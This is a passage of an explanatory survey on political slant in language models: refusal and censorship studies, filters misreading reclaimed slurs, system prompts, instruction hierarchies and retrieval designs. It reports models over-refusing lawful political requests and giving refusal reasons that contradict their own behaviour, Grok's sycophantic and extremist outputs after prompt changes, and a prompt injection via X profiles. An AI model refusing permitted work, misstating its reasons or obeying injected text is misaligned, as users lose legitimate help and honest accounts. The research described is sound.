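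None of these tests reveals why a model refuses. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* tries to separate political refusals from ones that prevent harm. Its researchers took politically sensitive requests, reduced each to its topics, and asked only "Can you answer questions about" those topics. A model that declines even this is refusing the subject rather than anything harmful in the request. If *R*<sub>r</sub> is the refusal rate for the original requests and *R*<sub>c</sub> the rate for the reduced ones, then

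*S* = 1 − *R*<sub>c</sub>/*R*<sub>r</sub>

is the share of refusals that disappears. A model that refused 40% of the originals and 10% of the reduced versions would have *S* = 0.75, and the researchers would count the remaining 10% as censorship. Most of the seven models they tested, which are now old, showed some. Their definition of refusal includes the reply "I don't know", however, so a model that lacks information could look like one that is hiding it.

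### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using versions from 2023 and 2025. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, although they could not get all 100 from Ernie Bot at every setting. They used the models' APIs, which may behave differently from the companies' apps.

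BaiChuan refused 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" in replies of limited length. A long evasive reply therefore counted as an answer, so they also measured length and accuracy. The Chinese models' answers were generally shorter, even excluding refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models on this measure.

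Some of the inaccurate replies contradicted the premise of the question. One model's reply to a question about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng stated that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Other replies omitted the main point. One reply to a question about internet censorship described how the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

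The Chinese models might behave this way for reasons other than the law, such as having learned from Chinese text that censors and state media had already shaped. If that text were the whole explanation, the models should refuse much less in English than in Chinese. They did refuse somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

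Chinese companies might also have had weaker technology or different customers. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 of the less sensitive questions, on subjects for which Baidu's censored search engine returns information. A generally weak model should do badly on these too, but the gap in refusals mostly closed, which is good evidence against a lack of technical skill. It is weaker evidence against the training text as a cause, because censorship removes text on exactly the sensitive subjects. However, missing text would more naturally produce errors than refusals.

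The timing also fits a legal cause, since ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect and the other three came out afterwards. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They describe their study as observational and do not claim that it shows regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still the most plausible main cause, because the rules require this behaviour and the regulator checks for it.

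Deployed services can also refuse questions that are not about politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong caused the refusal.

### Newer Chinese models

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) compared requests about China with requests about foreign subjects. The table shows how often four Chinese models openly refused in English.

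| Model | About China | About foreign subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

These rates are much higher than Pan and Xu's, but the requests were different, so they do not show that censorship has increased. Comparing the rates within each row is more useful. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen usually dealt with sensitive requests about other countries, so a general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain their refusals about China. Doubao refused most requests of both kinds, yet it had by far the fewest filter blocks in March 2025, so counting only filter blocks could make a restrictive service look open.

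*InfoOps Bench* found a similar contrast. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, although such claims appear in mainstream Western reporting. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models in the benchmark.

In April 2026, a CEIAS researcher put 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and separately about Taiwan, to four Chinese models, on subjects from cuisine to human rights. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 replaced the answer with official Chinese statements about a third of the time, and DeepSeek V3.2 about a quarter of the time. A count of refusals would miss these replies. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi started with Australia but soon moved on to China's commitment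 to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The topic affected how often this happened, but China's relationship with the country did not.

On the ten most affected topics, material about China displaced much or all of the answer far more often in Mandarin:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
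| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Qwen did much worse on questions about Taiwan, failing on 97.5% of them. It began its reply to one about the national cuisine by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS thinks the regulations probably caused these substitutions, which is plausible given the pressure to avoid both forbidden answers and refusals. But state media in the training text could also have supplied such phrases. The study asked each question once per language, used Claude to score the answers, and reached the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts. A host's system prompt could have influenced some results.

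### Requests to criticise governments

American models also refuse some political requests, more often when the target is a repressive government. In March 2026 the Oversight Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia. It switched off the hosting companies' content filters, so the refusals most likely came from the models.

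On average the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
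| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The developer's country does not explain this pattern. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had as large a gap as the two DeepSeek models, while Gemini 3 Flash had none. DeepSeek's models did stand out when the Board asked for opinions on China. Whenever they answered, they said there was no good reason to protest against any of the Chinese authorities in the test.

Some refusals also included reasons that did not match the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. One refusal included the claim that it could not make a flyer about "any other political leader" either, but the model wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board found no sign of a rule covering all political leaders.

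The Board could not determine the cause. It suggests that models may have absorbed restrictions from their training text, that later training may have made them cautious, or that companies may have worried about legal risk. Concern for the user's safety could also produce the pattern without any government pressure. In answers that opposed protesting, 57% of the explanations mentioned risk when the government was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was permissive. Handing out a flyer against the Thai king in Bangkok is more dangerous than handing out one against King Charles in London. The same caution makes little sense for a protester in Brisbane, the example in ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

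Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about any other permissive place. The two Claude models refused them most often. The political sensitivity of a subject may matter more than local law. The Claude models in this test are several generations old. The newer Claude Opus 5 showed no such reluctance about China in *InfoOps Bench*, where it complied with 83% of requests involving claims critical of China and 70% of those involving harmless claims.

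### Over-refusal and cautious answers

Claude Opus 5's 70% suggests a different problem. The model did not provide the requested help for nearly a third of the harmless requests, which *InfoOps Bench* attributes to broad political caution. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of governments almost identically in the Oversight Board's test, but it refused nearly a quarter of requests for lawful criticism of governments that permit such criticism. A model can thus be even-handed and still refuse too much. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with nearly all harmless requests but refused most of those critical of China, so a low overall rate of over-refusal does not rule out political censorship.

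How often a model over-refuses depends heavily on the requests, so no single number describes it. On questions about books, for example, models now almost never refuse. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries and 200 comparable books with no such record. They used 17 differently worded prompts for each book and got 40,800 answers, of which 30 (0.07%) were refusals.

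The models gave warnings instead of refusing. Phrases such as "mature content" were 8 to 15 percentage points more common in answers about the restricted books, and hedging that left the judgment to the user was 2 to 5 points more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap in warnings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, fell in between, which suggests that Chinese rules have little influence on how models discuss American school libraries.

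Some of these warnings were needed to answer the question. The largest gap, 19 points, came from a prompt asking why a book had been challenged, which can't be answered correctly without mentioning the objections. The models' treatment of sexual content is harder to justify. By the study's estimate, about 65% of the restricted books and 5% of the others contain it, but the answers mentioned it for 78–97% of the restricted books and 38–51% of the others. The researchers counted phrases automatically, so these figures may include statements that a book contains no sexual content. Even so, a parent or librarian who relied on these answers could get an exaggerated idea of what is in the books.

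Yu and colleagues conclude that companies have moved from refusing to giving answers with cautions. Their results are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because they tested each model only once and have no earlier results for comparison. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* gives an example of a partial refusal, a reply that begins "I do not endorse" and then provides some of the help. A test that sorts replies only into refusals and answers must count partial refusals as one or the other, and its over-refusal rate depends partly on that choice.

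### When a filter misreads context

Filters can block harmless text because they process the words without information about who wrote them or why. For example, reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride, so the same word can be abusive in one post and friendly in another.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four built for moderation and four general-purpose, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged all of the reclaimed uses as harmful and nearly all of the abusive ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart. Its developers designed it to check requests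 to chatbots rather than social media posts, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but people also paste posts into chatbots and ask about them.

The other models did only slightly better. Agreement with the community's judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.30 across all the models. It was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black Americans. Only two models, both from OpenAI and given extra instructions, were right more often than a program that labelled every post as reclaimed.

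Revising a filter's written policy helped only partly. Google's ShieldGemma takes its policy as text input, so Chance and Chang added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. The filter would therefore block fewer friendly posts but miss more real abuse. WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3 did not allow this change through instructions, so a company using either one would have to retrain it or choose another filter.

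## System prompts: changing answers by standing instruction

Chance and Chang changed what a filter flagged by adding one sentence to its written policy. A company can similarly change a chat model's own answers by editing the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's conversation.

### What the prompt contains and why companies use it

A system prompt can set the model's role and tone, list the tools it may use, and tell it how to handle contested questions. It often has several authors. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the developer tells the model to be a helpful assistant, the deployer tells it to provide healthy recipes, and the user asks what to cook. The user sees neither instruction, and the deployer may not see the developer's. System prompts can be very long. The CFA Institute's *AI Bias by Design* (2025) describes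 a leaked 24,000-token prompt said to be Claude's.

A system prompt works because it is part of the text the model uses to predict its answer. Including "present both sides of policy disputes" makes the model more likely to give the cases for and against rent caps. The model's parameters stay the same, and deleting the instruction ends its effect.

Retraining requires example prompts, computing power and a new round of tests. Editing a system prompt takes minutes, and the change applies to every new conversation, so a single employee can quickly make a bad edit as well as a good one. A deployer can edit the prompt without access to the model's parameters, and can give two products built on one model quite different instructions. The main ongoing requirement is the computation needed to process the extra text.

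### How a model learns which instruction wins

To a pretrained model, the system prompt and the user's message are both just text, so developers have to train it to rank them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out OpenAI's order: system messages from OpenAI come first, then those from the "developer" (OpenAI's word for the deployer), then the user's, then the output of tools such as web search. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible replies and *C<sub>i</sub>* the set that satisfies the *i*-th source. Starting from the top,

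*B<sub>i</sub>* = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C<sub>i</sub>* if any reply satisfies both, and *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise.

Suppose a deployer tells the model to give both sides of every policy dispute, and a user writes, "Answer in French and give only the case for rent caps." No reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's conflicting instruction. Applied strictly, this rule would also discard the request for French, because it treats everything from one source as a single block. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the part that conflicts, which is more useful. The paper used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite half of the user prompts to clash with the system prompt, so the model being trained had to work out whether there was a conflict before it could earn a reward.

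Guo and colleagues used simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, and wrote a short program for each to check whether a reply obeyed the higher-priority instruction. During training, a second model repeatedly tested user messages against the first and revised them based on which ones worked. The first model received rewards for resisting. To keep it from learning to refuse anything that mentioned a password, some tasks included a password that was not confidential and counted a refusal as a failure.

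After this training, GPT-5 Mini handled 95% of test conflicts between system and user correctly, up from 84%. For conflicts between system and deployer, the figure stayed at 86%. The training had a small drawback, as a score meant to reflect users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the training data from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which two sources ask for different tasks, such as a summary and a poem. Adding such cases improved two open-weight models on tasks they had not seen in training. Even so, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the ranking of instructions in commercial models as brittle, because a model can still give a user's request more weight than the system prompt.

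Where a fact appears also affects a model's answers when the system prompt and the user's message don't conflict. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six wrote more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. A saved note about a user's religion could therefore affect answers more if the service puts it in the system prompt than if the user types it.

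### Gemini's images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black people in Nazi uniforms, which *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* calls "a botched attempt at racial inclusivity". Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where that was plainly wrong. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

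"Tuned" could mean training or a standing instruction, so the episode may not have been a prompt failure. But it illustrates a common weakness of broad instructions. A rule that improves pictures of doctors also applies to pictures of German soldiers in 1943, unless someone anticipates the exception.

### Grok, from February 2025 to August 2026

The best-documented prompt failures involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok briefly stopped using such sources. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

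On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when asked about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person. xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

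The July case was worse, and its cause is less clear. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a published instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed other instructions, which it said an update to separate code had mistakenly restored. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told Grok to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, so it would answer extremist posts in kind.

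xAI said it had found these lines through experiments on the prompt, a sensible method, though outsiders could not check the results. The faulty update was live for 16 hours. xAI then disabled the bot, removed the old code and published a new prompt. Within about a week it had restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so it evidently did not consider that permission the main cause.

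xAI later used a system prompt instruction to address behavior that had not started with a bad instruction. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's views first. xAI attributed this to the model identifying xAI as its developer and looking for the company's position. The new instruction, quoted by Willison (2025), was that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

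In November 2025, Grok's replies described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions written to provoke such answers, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reports that xAI changed the system prompt to limit Grok's use of older posts by Musk and the company.

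In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat false accusations and a call for violence against Musk by putting the text in their X profiles. A profile is material for the model to read and should rank below every instruction. The explanation in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) came from Grok itself, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

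### How far the prompts moved Grok's politics

In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompts in use by July 11 had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but with a July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

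However, FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that about a third of the answers moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. "Politically incorrect" does not specify a position on abortion, so the model's position has to come from its training. Musk complained that month that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved Grok's problems, and he blamed the underlying model. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the public version's slant.

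### Instructions to be neutral

Companies can also use the prompt to reduce slant. In the 2025 survey of about 10,000 Americans by Westwood, Hall and colleagues, simply asking models to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", so readers may have been responding partly to a cautious tone rather than to a fairer choice of arguments.

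In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific instruction. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer each of 200 Reddit questions on 20 divisive American issues in four ways. The balanced version gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants, who also rated other models' answers, stated their position on an issue and then rated their approval of an answer from 0 to 1.

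| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

The balanced instruction almost closed the gap. It raised conservatives' approval by 0.08 and cost only 0.03 among liberals.

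An answer can have a small gap because both sides dislike it equally. Stray and colleagues therefore define a neutral answer as the one with the smallest gap among those on the Pareto frontier, where no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. Grok's default answers also had a small gap (−0.01), but they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answers.

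The balanced format worked less well on some issues. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of an answer that took their side, and liberals' approval on cutting police budgets was 14% lower. Some participants objected to seeing the other side at all, and one wrote that school vouchers had no second side. The study covered disputes about values, so it does not show that this format suits questions of fact. Giving a paragraph each to a true claim and a false one would overcorrect. Hall warns that neutrality is "not a panacea" (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

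A short instruction can also have little effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values shape their answers, added "Don't give a biased answer" to users' messages, which reduced bias in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but did little for Opus 4.7. The much longer public prompt from the Claude site cut bias by more than half in both 4.6 and 4.7. It did not make the models' written reasoning more open about the influence of their values, so the remaining bias would be no easier to detect by reading that reasoning.

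Anthropic says its system prompt makes a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method". Training can evidently have much of the same effect, since Claude Mythos 5.1 passed nearly all of Anthropic's paired requests without one.

A single correction is also unlikely to work across languages, because *Clash of Languages* found that the effect of language changed direction from topic to topic. An instruction to lean slightly further right in French, for example, could improve answers on one topic and worsen them on another.

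System prompts also affect refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses "response bias" in its statistical sense, a general readiness to give one kind of response. Its finding implies that a prompt urging caution mostly makes a model refuse more often, and does less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Instructions that have nothing to do with politics can create slant too, as the Washington Post's formatting rules did with GPT-5.5.

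### What published prompts reveal

In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the very few major AI companies that published their system prompts, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The lack of published prompts from other companies limits outside testing, and is why Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts when it compared models for political slant.

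Readable system prompts have proved useful. Users caught the February 2025 instruction because they could see it, and the New York Times needed Grok's old prompts for its comparison. Publishing prompts also lets outsiders see how a company responds to a failure, as when xAI added lines about Musk's opinions.

But a published prompt may not explain a model's behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the official prompt asked for sources representing all parties and did not tell Grok to consult Musk. After the "white genocide" posts, heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions in the files on GitHub and no sign of influence on content. In April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes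 after racist responses* (2025) suggests that further training or another hidden control was responsible, though different search results could also have changed the answers.

Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the published system prompt is the one in use. They can give it to the model through the programming interface and compare the answers with those in the company's app. A consistent difference would suggest an unpublished instruction, a filter or a different version of the model, but would not show which.

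Many companies keep their prompts secret for commercial or security reasons. *AISPA* (2026) proposes that independent auditors review prompts confidentially before release, checking for manipulation, conflicts of interest and unfairness, and that the public can see which products passed. This would cover companies that refuse to publish their prompts. Auditors would also have to check every later change, because a review before release would have missed the edit to Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. one day in May.

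Users seem to want more than certification by an auditor. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted to know about system prompts and have some control over them. They gave priority to privacy and freedom from bias. The US government, as a customer, has also begun to press for disclosure.

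## Adding an outside knowledge source: how the layer works

A knowledge layer can supply a study that wasn't in the model's training data, which a system prompt telling the model to give both sides of the rent question can't do. None of the designs below changes the model's parameters, so a deployer can add one to almost any model and update the layer's facts by editing a document.

### Searching the open web

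After a web search, the service takes passages from a few of the pages it found and gives them to the model with the question. The prompt in *CatRAG* (2026) has a typical layout. It starts with an instruction to use the evidence and to answer "Not enough information" if the passages are insufficient, followed by the passages in numbered blocks and then the question. If the model cites the passage numbers, a reader can check where each claim came from.

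Web search is most useful for recent facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that final would still name Argentina as champions, and one news report in its input could correct it.

The deployer does not control what people publish or how the search engine ranks it, and even a neutral query can return mostly one side. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) tested searches of Wikipedia, a snapshot of the web and live search results on contested questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. The results covered every listed perspective for only 40% of the questions.

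Newer search models have a similar weakness. *MULTI3IR* (2026) tested three of them and found that the top 20 results concentrated on one dominant perspective. Separate searches using a description of each perspective found the missing documents. A service could run one search for each side of a dispute, but it would first need a list of the sides.

### Searching a curated collection

A deployer can instead choose the documents itself, such as a city's housing reports and a set of academic studies. It splits them into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector *q*, and the system ranks each passage *d* by cosine similarity:

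cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding model that represents each text as 1,024 numbers. The system searches about 52,000 documents, takes the 50 closest to the question and passes five of them to the language model.

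Cosine similarity measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true, recent or fair. If the curator left out the relevant material, the system will still supply the nearest passages it has, however irrelevant. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes one remedy, called corrective RAG, in which a small model grades the retrieved passages and the system can search the web instead if the grade is low. This fills some gaps, but the deployer loses the control over sources that it wanted from a curated collection.

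### Ranking for variety

Ranking by similarity alone tends to pick several documents that repeat one another. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a rule called maximal marginal relevance, which penalises repetition. The system picks documents one at a time, each time choosing the one with the highest value of

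λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity to the documents already chosen

where the similarity is to whichever chosen document is closest. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much relevance counts against novelty.

Suppose there is room for two documents about rent caps. A1 and A2 argue view A, with relevance 0.90 and 0.88, and are nearly copies of each other (similarity 0.95). B1 argues view B, with relevance 0.80 and a similarity to A1 of 0.40. Plain ranking picks A1 and A2, so the model sees only view A. With λ = 0.7, A1 still comes first, and the scores for second place are

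A2: 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.331

B1: 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.44

B1 is selected, so the model now receives both views. But the result depends on λ. At 0.9, A2 would score 0.697 and B1 0.68, so the model would again receive only view A. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tests values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and uses the best for each dataset, which requires a set of questions with known good answers.

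The rule found view B only because B1 happened to be worded differently from A1. Suppose the collection also contains A3, which argues view A from an unusual angle, with relevance 0.85 and a similarity to A1 of only 0.35. A3 scores 0.49 and takes second place from B1. The rule can also pass over an opposing view because its wording is too similar. "Rent caps reduce building" and "rent caps do not reduce building" share nearly all their words and may get similar vectors. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* that "semantic diversity need not imply viewpoint coverage". In their example, a question about how people perceive corruption in institutions, the variety rule kept choosing documents from three of the four viewpoints and never reached the fourth, that of people who saw no corruption.

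Duan and colleagues therefore trained a ranking model on documents that already had viewpoint labels. For each pair of candidates, it learned to prefer the one that would add more viewpoints to those already selected. The trained model needs no labels, and in the corruption example it found all four viewpoints. But someone has to decide what counts as a separate viewpoint when labelling the training documents.

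*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* reports that the variety rule consistently lowered ranking quality in collections that cover a narrow field. This is partly to be expected, because the measure rewards relevance and the rule gives up some relevance for variety.

### A quota for each side

Yang and colleagues' system selects documents by viewpoint. A small classifier labels the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral on the question, and the system takes the top two for, the top two against and one neutral. If a category is short, the system looks further down the ranking, as far as the 50th document. If it still has fewer than five documents, it fills the remaining places by rank, regardless of viewpoint.

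The classifier takes about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, roughly 1.5% of the time the model needs to write an answer. Most of its mistakes involve confusing supporting documents with opposing ones. For 23% to 31% of the questions, at least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label.

A comparison with the variety rule supports the argument for explicit labels. Yang and colleagues planted one-sided documents in the collection. When these documents argued against the proposals in question, the variety rule let fewer of them through than the quota did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), but the answers leaned further toward the planted side under the variety rule than under the quota.

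The quota assumes that a question has two sides which deserve equal space, so it suits disputes about values better than questions of fact.

### Looking up facts in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as linked statements called triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. To answer a question, the system identifies the subject and relation in it, finds the matching triple and gives the object to the model. *Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) describes triples in a Microsoft customer service system, including one stating that Microsoft 365 Business Basic is $7.20 per user per month. If a price changes, an employee edits one entry.

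The system may fail to match the user's words to the graph. Zhu and Mandivarapu convert names into vectors so that the system can match "M365 Business Basic" to "Microsoft 365 Business Basic", and they accept a match only if its similarity is above a set threshold. If the threshold is too low, the system might return the $15 price of Business Standard instead, and if it is too high, the system might find no match.

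Contested claims fit badly into this format. The triple (rent caps, reduce, housing supply) leaves out which caps, by how much, over what period and according to whom. A graph can store the claim as a particular study's finding, but it then needs an entry for every study that disagrees, and the system must decide which entries to retrieve. Graphs are therefore better at correcting a false date or price than an omission or loaded wording.

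### Adding instructions before the model answers

Another component predicts the model's likely slant and adds instructions to counter it. The quota system adds a general warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides.

The PyPI page for *precorrect*, a free software tool, describes a more specific version. The deployer writes a list of correction rules, each with optional trigger words. The tool finds the rules whose triggers appear in the question, adds them as instructions above the question, and sends both to the model. One sample rule, with the triggers "consensus" and "scholars", is a warning not to present a minority scholarly position as the mainstream one.

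In the page's example, a small model was asked whether Einstein failed mathematics as a student. Without rules, it repeated the myth. With general rules about critical reasoning, its answer expressed doubt but did not correct the myth. It answered correctly only when a rule contained the relevant fact, which made that rule a small piece of outside knowledge.

De Genua (2026) built the tool for a theology website after finding that a model added common misreadings even when its sources did not contain them (*Clean corpus, biased anyway*). But a correction can also take a side. His rules treat the "yoke" in Matthew 11:29 as a claim of legal authority within Judaism, and a sample test on the download page fails any answer containing the phrase "symbol of burden". That historical reading may well be right, but a Christian who follows Augustine or Calvin would see the rule as biased.

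The tool can also apply its rules only to questions that the model answers inconsistently when asked repeatedly. This avoids unnecessary instructions, but it would miss a myth that the model repeats every time.

*DebiasRAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses social bias using a library of biased sentences. The system finds those closest to the user's question and rewrites them by swapping words, such as replacing "she" with "he" in a sentence about a nurse. It adds the rewritten sentences to the ordinary documents, discards anything still close to the biased originals, and ranks the rest by relevance and by distance from those originals. The method can only counter biases that resemble something in the library. It also relies on words with obvious opposites, such as "he" and "she", and most political arguments have no such opposites. Chu and colleagues tested it on older models, including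 GPT-2.

### Checking a finished answer claim by claim

A checker takes the model's answer and a set of documents, splits the answer into short factual claims, and looks for evidence on each. "New York abolished its rent rules decades ago, and rents then doubled" becomes two claims, so the checker can reject one without rejecting the other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. FActScore reports the share of claims that a reference collection supports, and SAFE runs searches to find evidence for each claim.

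Both methods treat the documents as a single source, so a claim can pass if one document supports it, even if three others contradict it. Liu and colleagues instead label every claim against every document as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. If *D*<sup>+</sup> is the number of documents that support a claim and *D*<sup>−</sup> the number that contradict it, the degree of conflict is

*D*<sup>−</sup> / (*D*<sup>+</sup> + *D*<sup>−</sup>)

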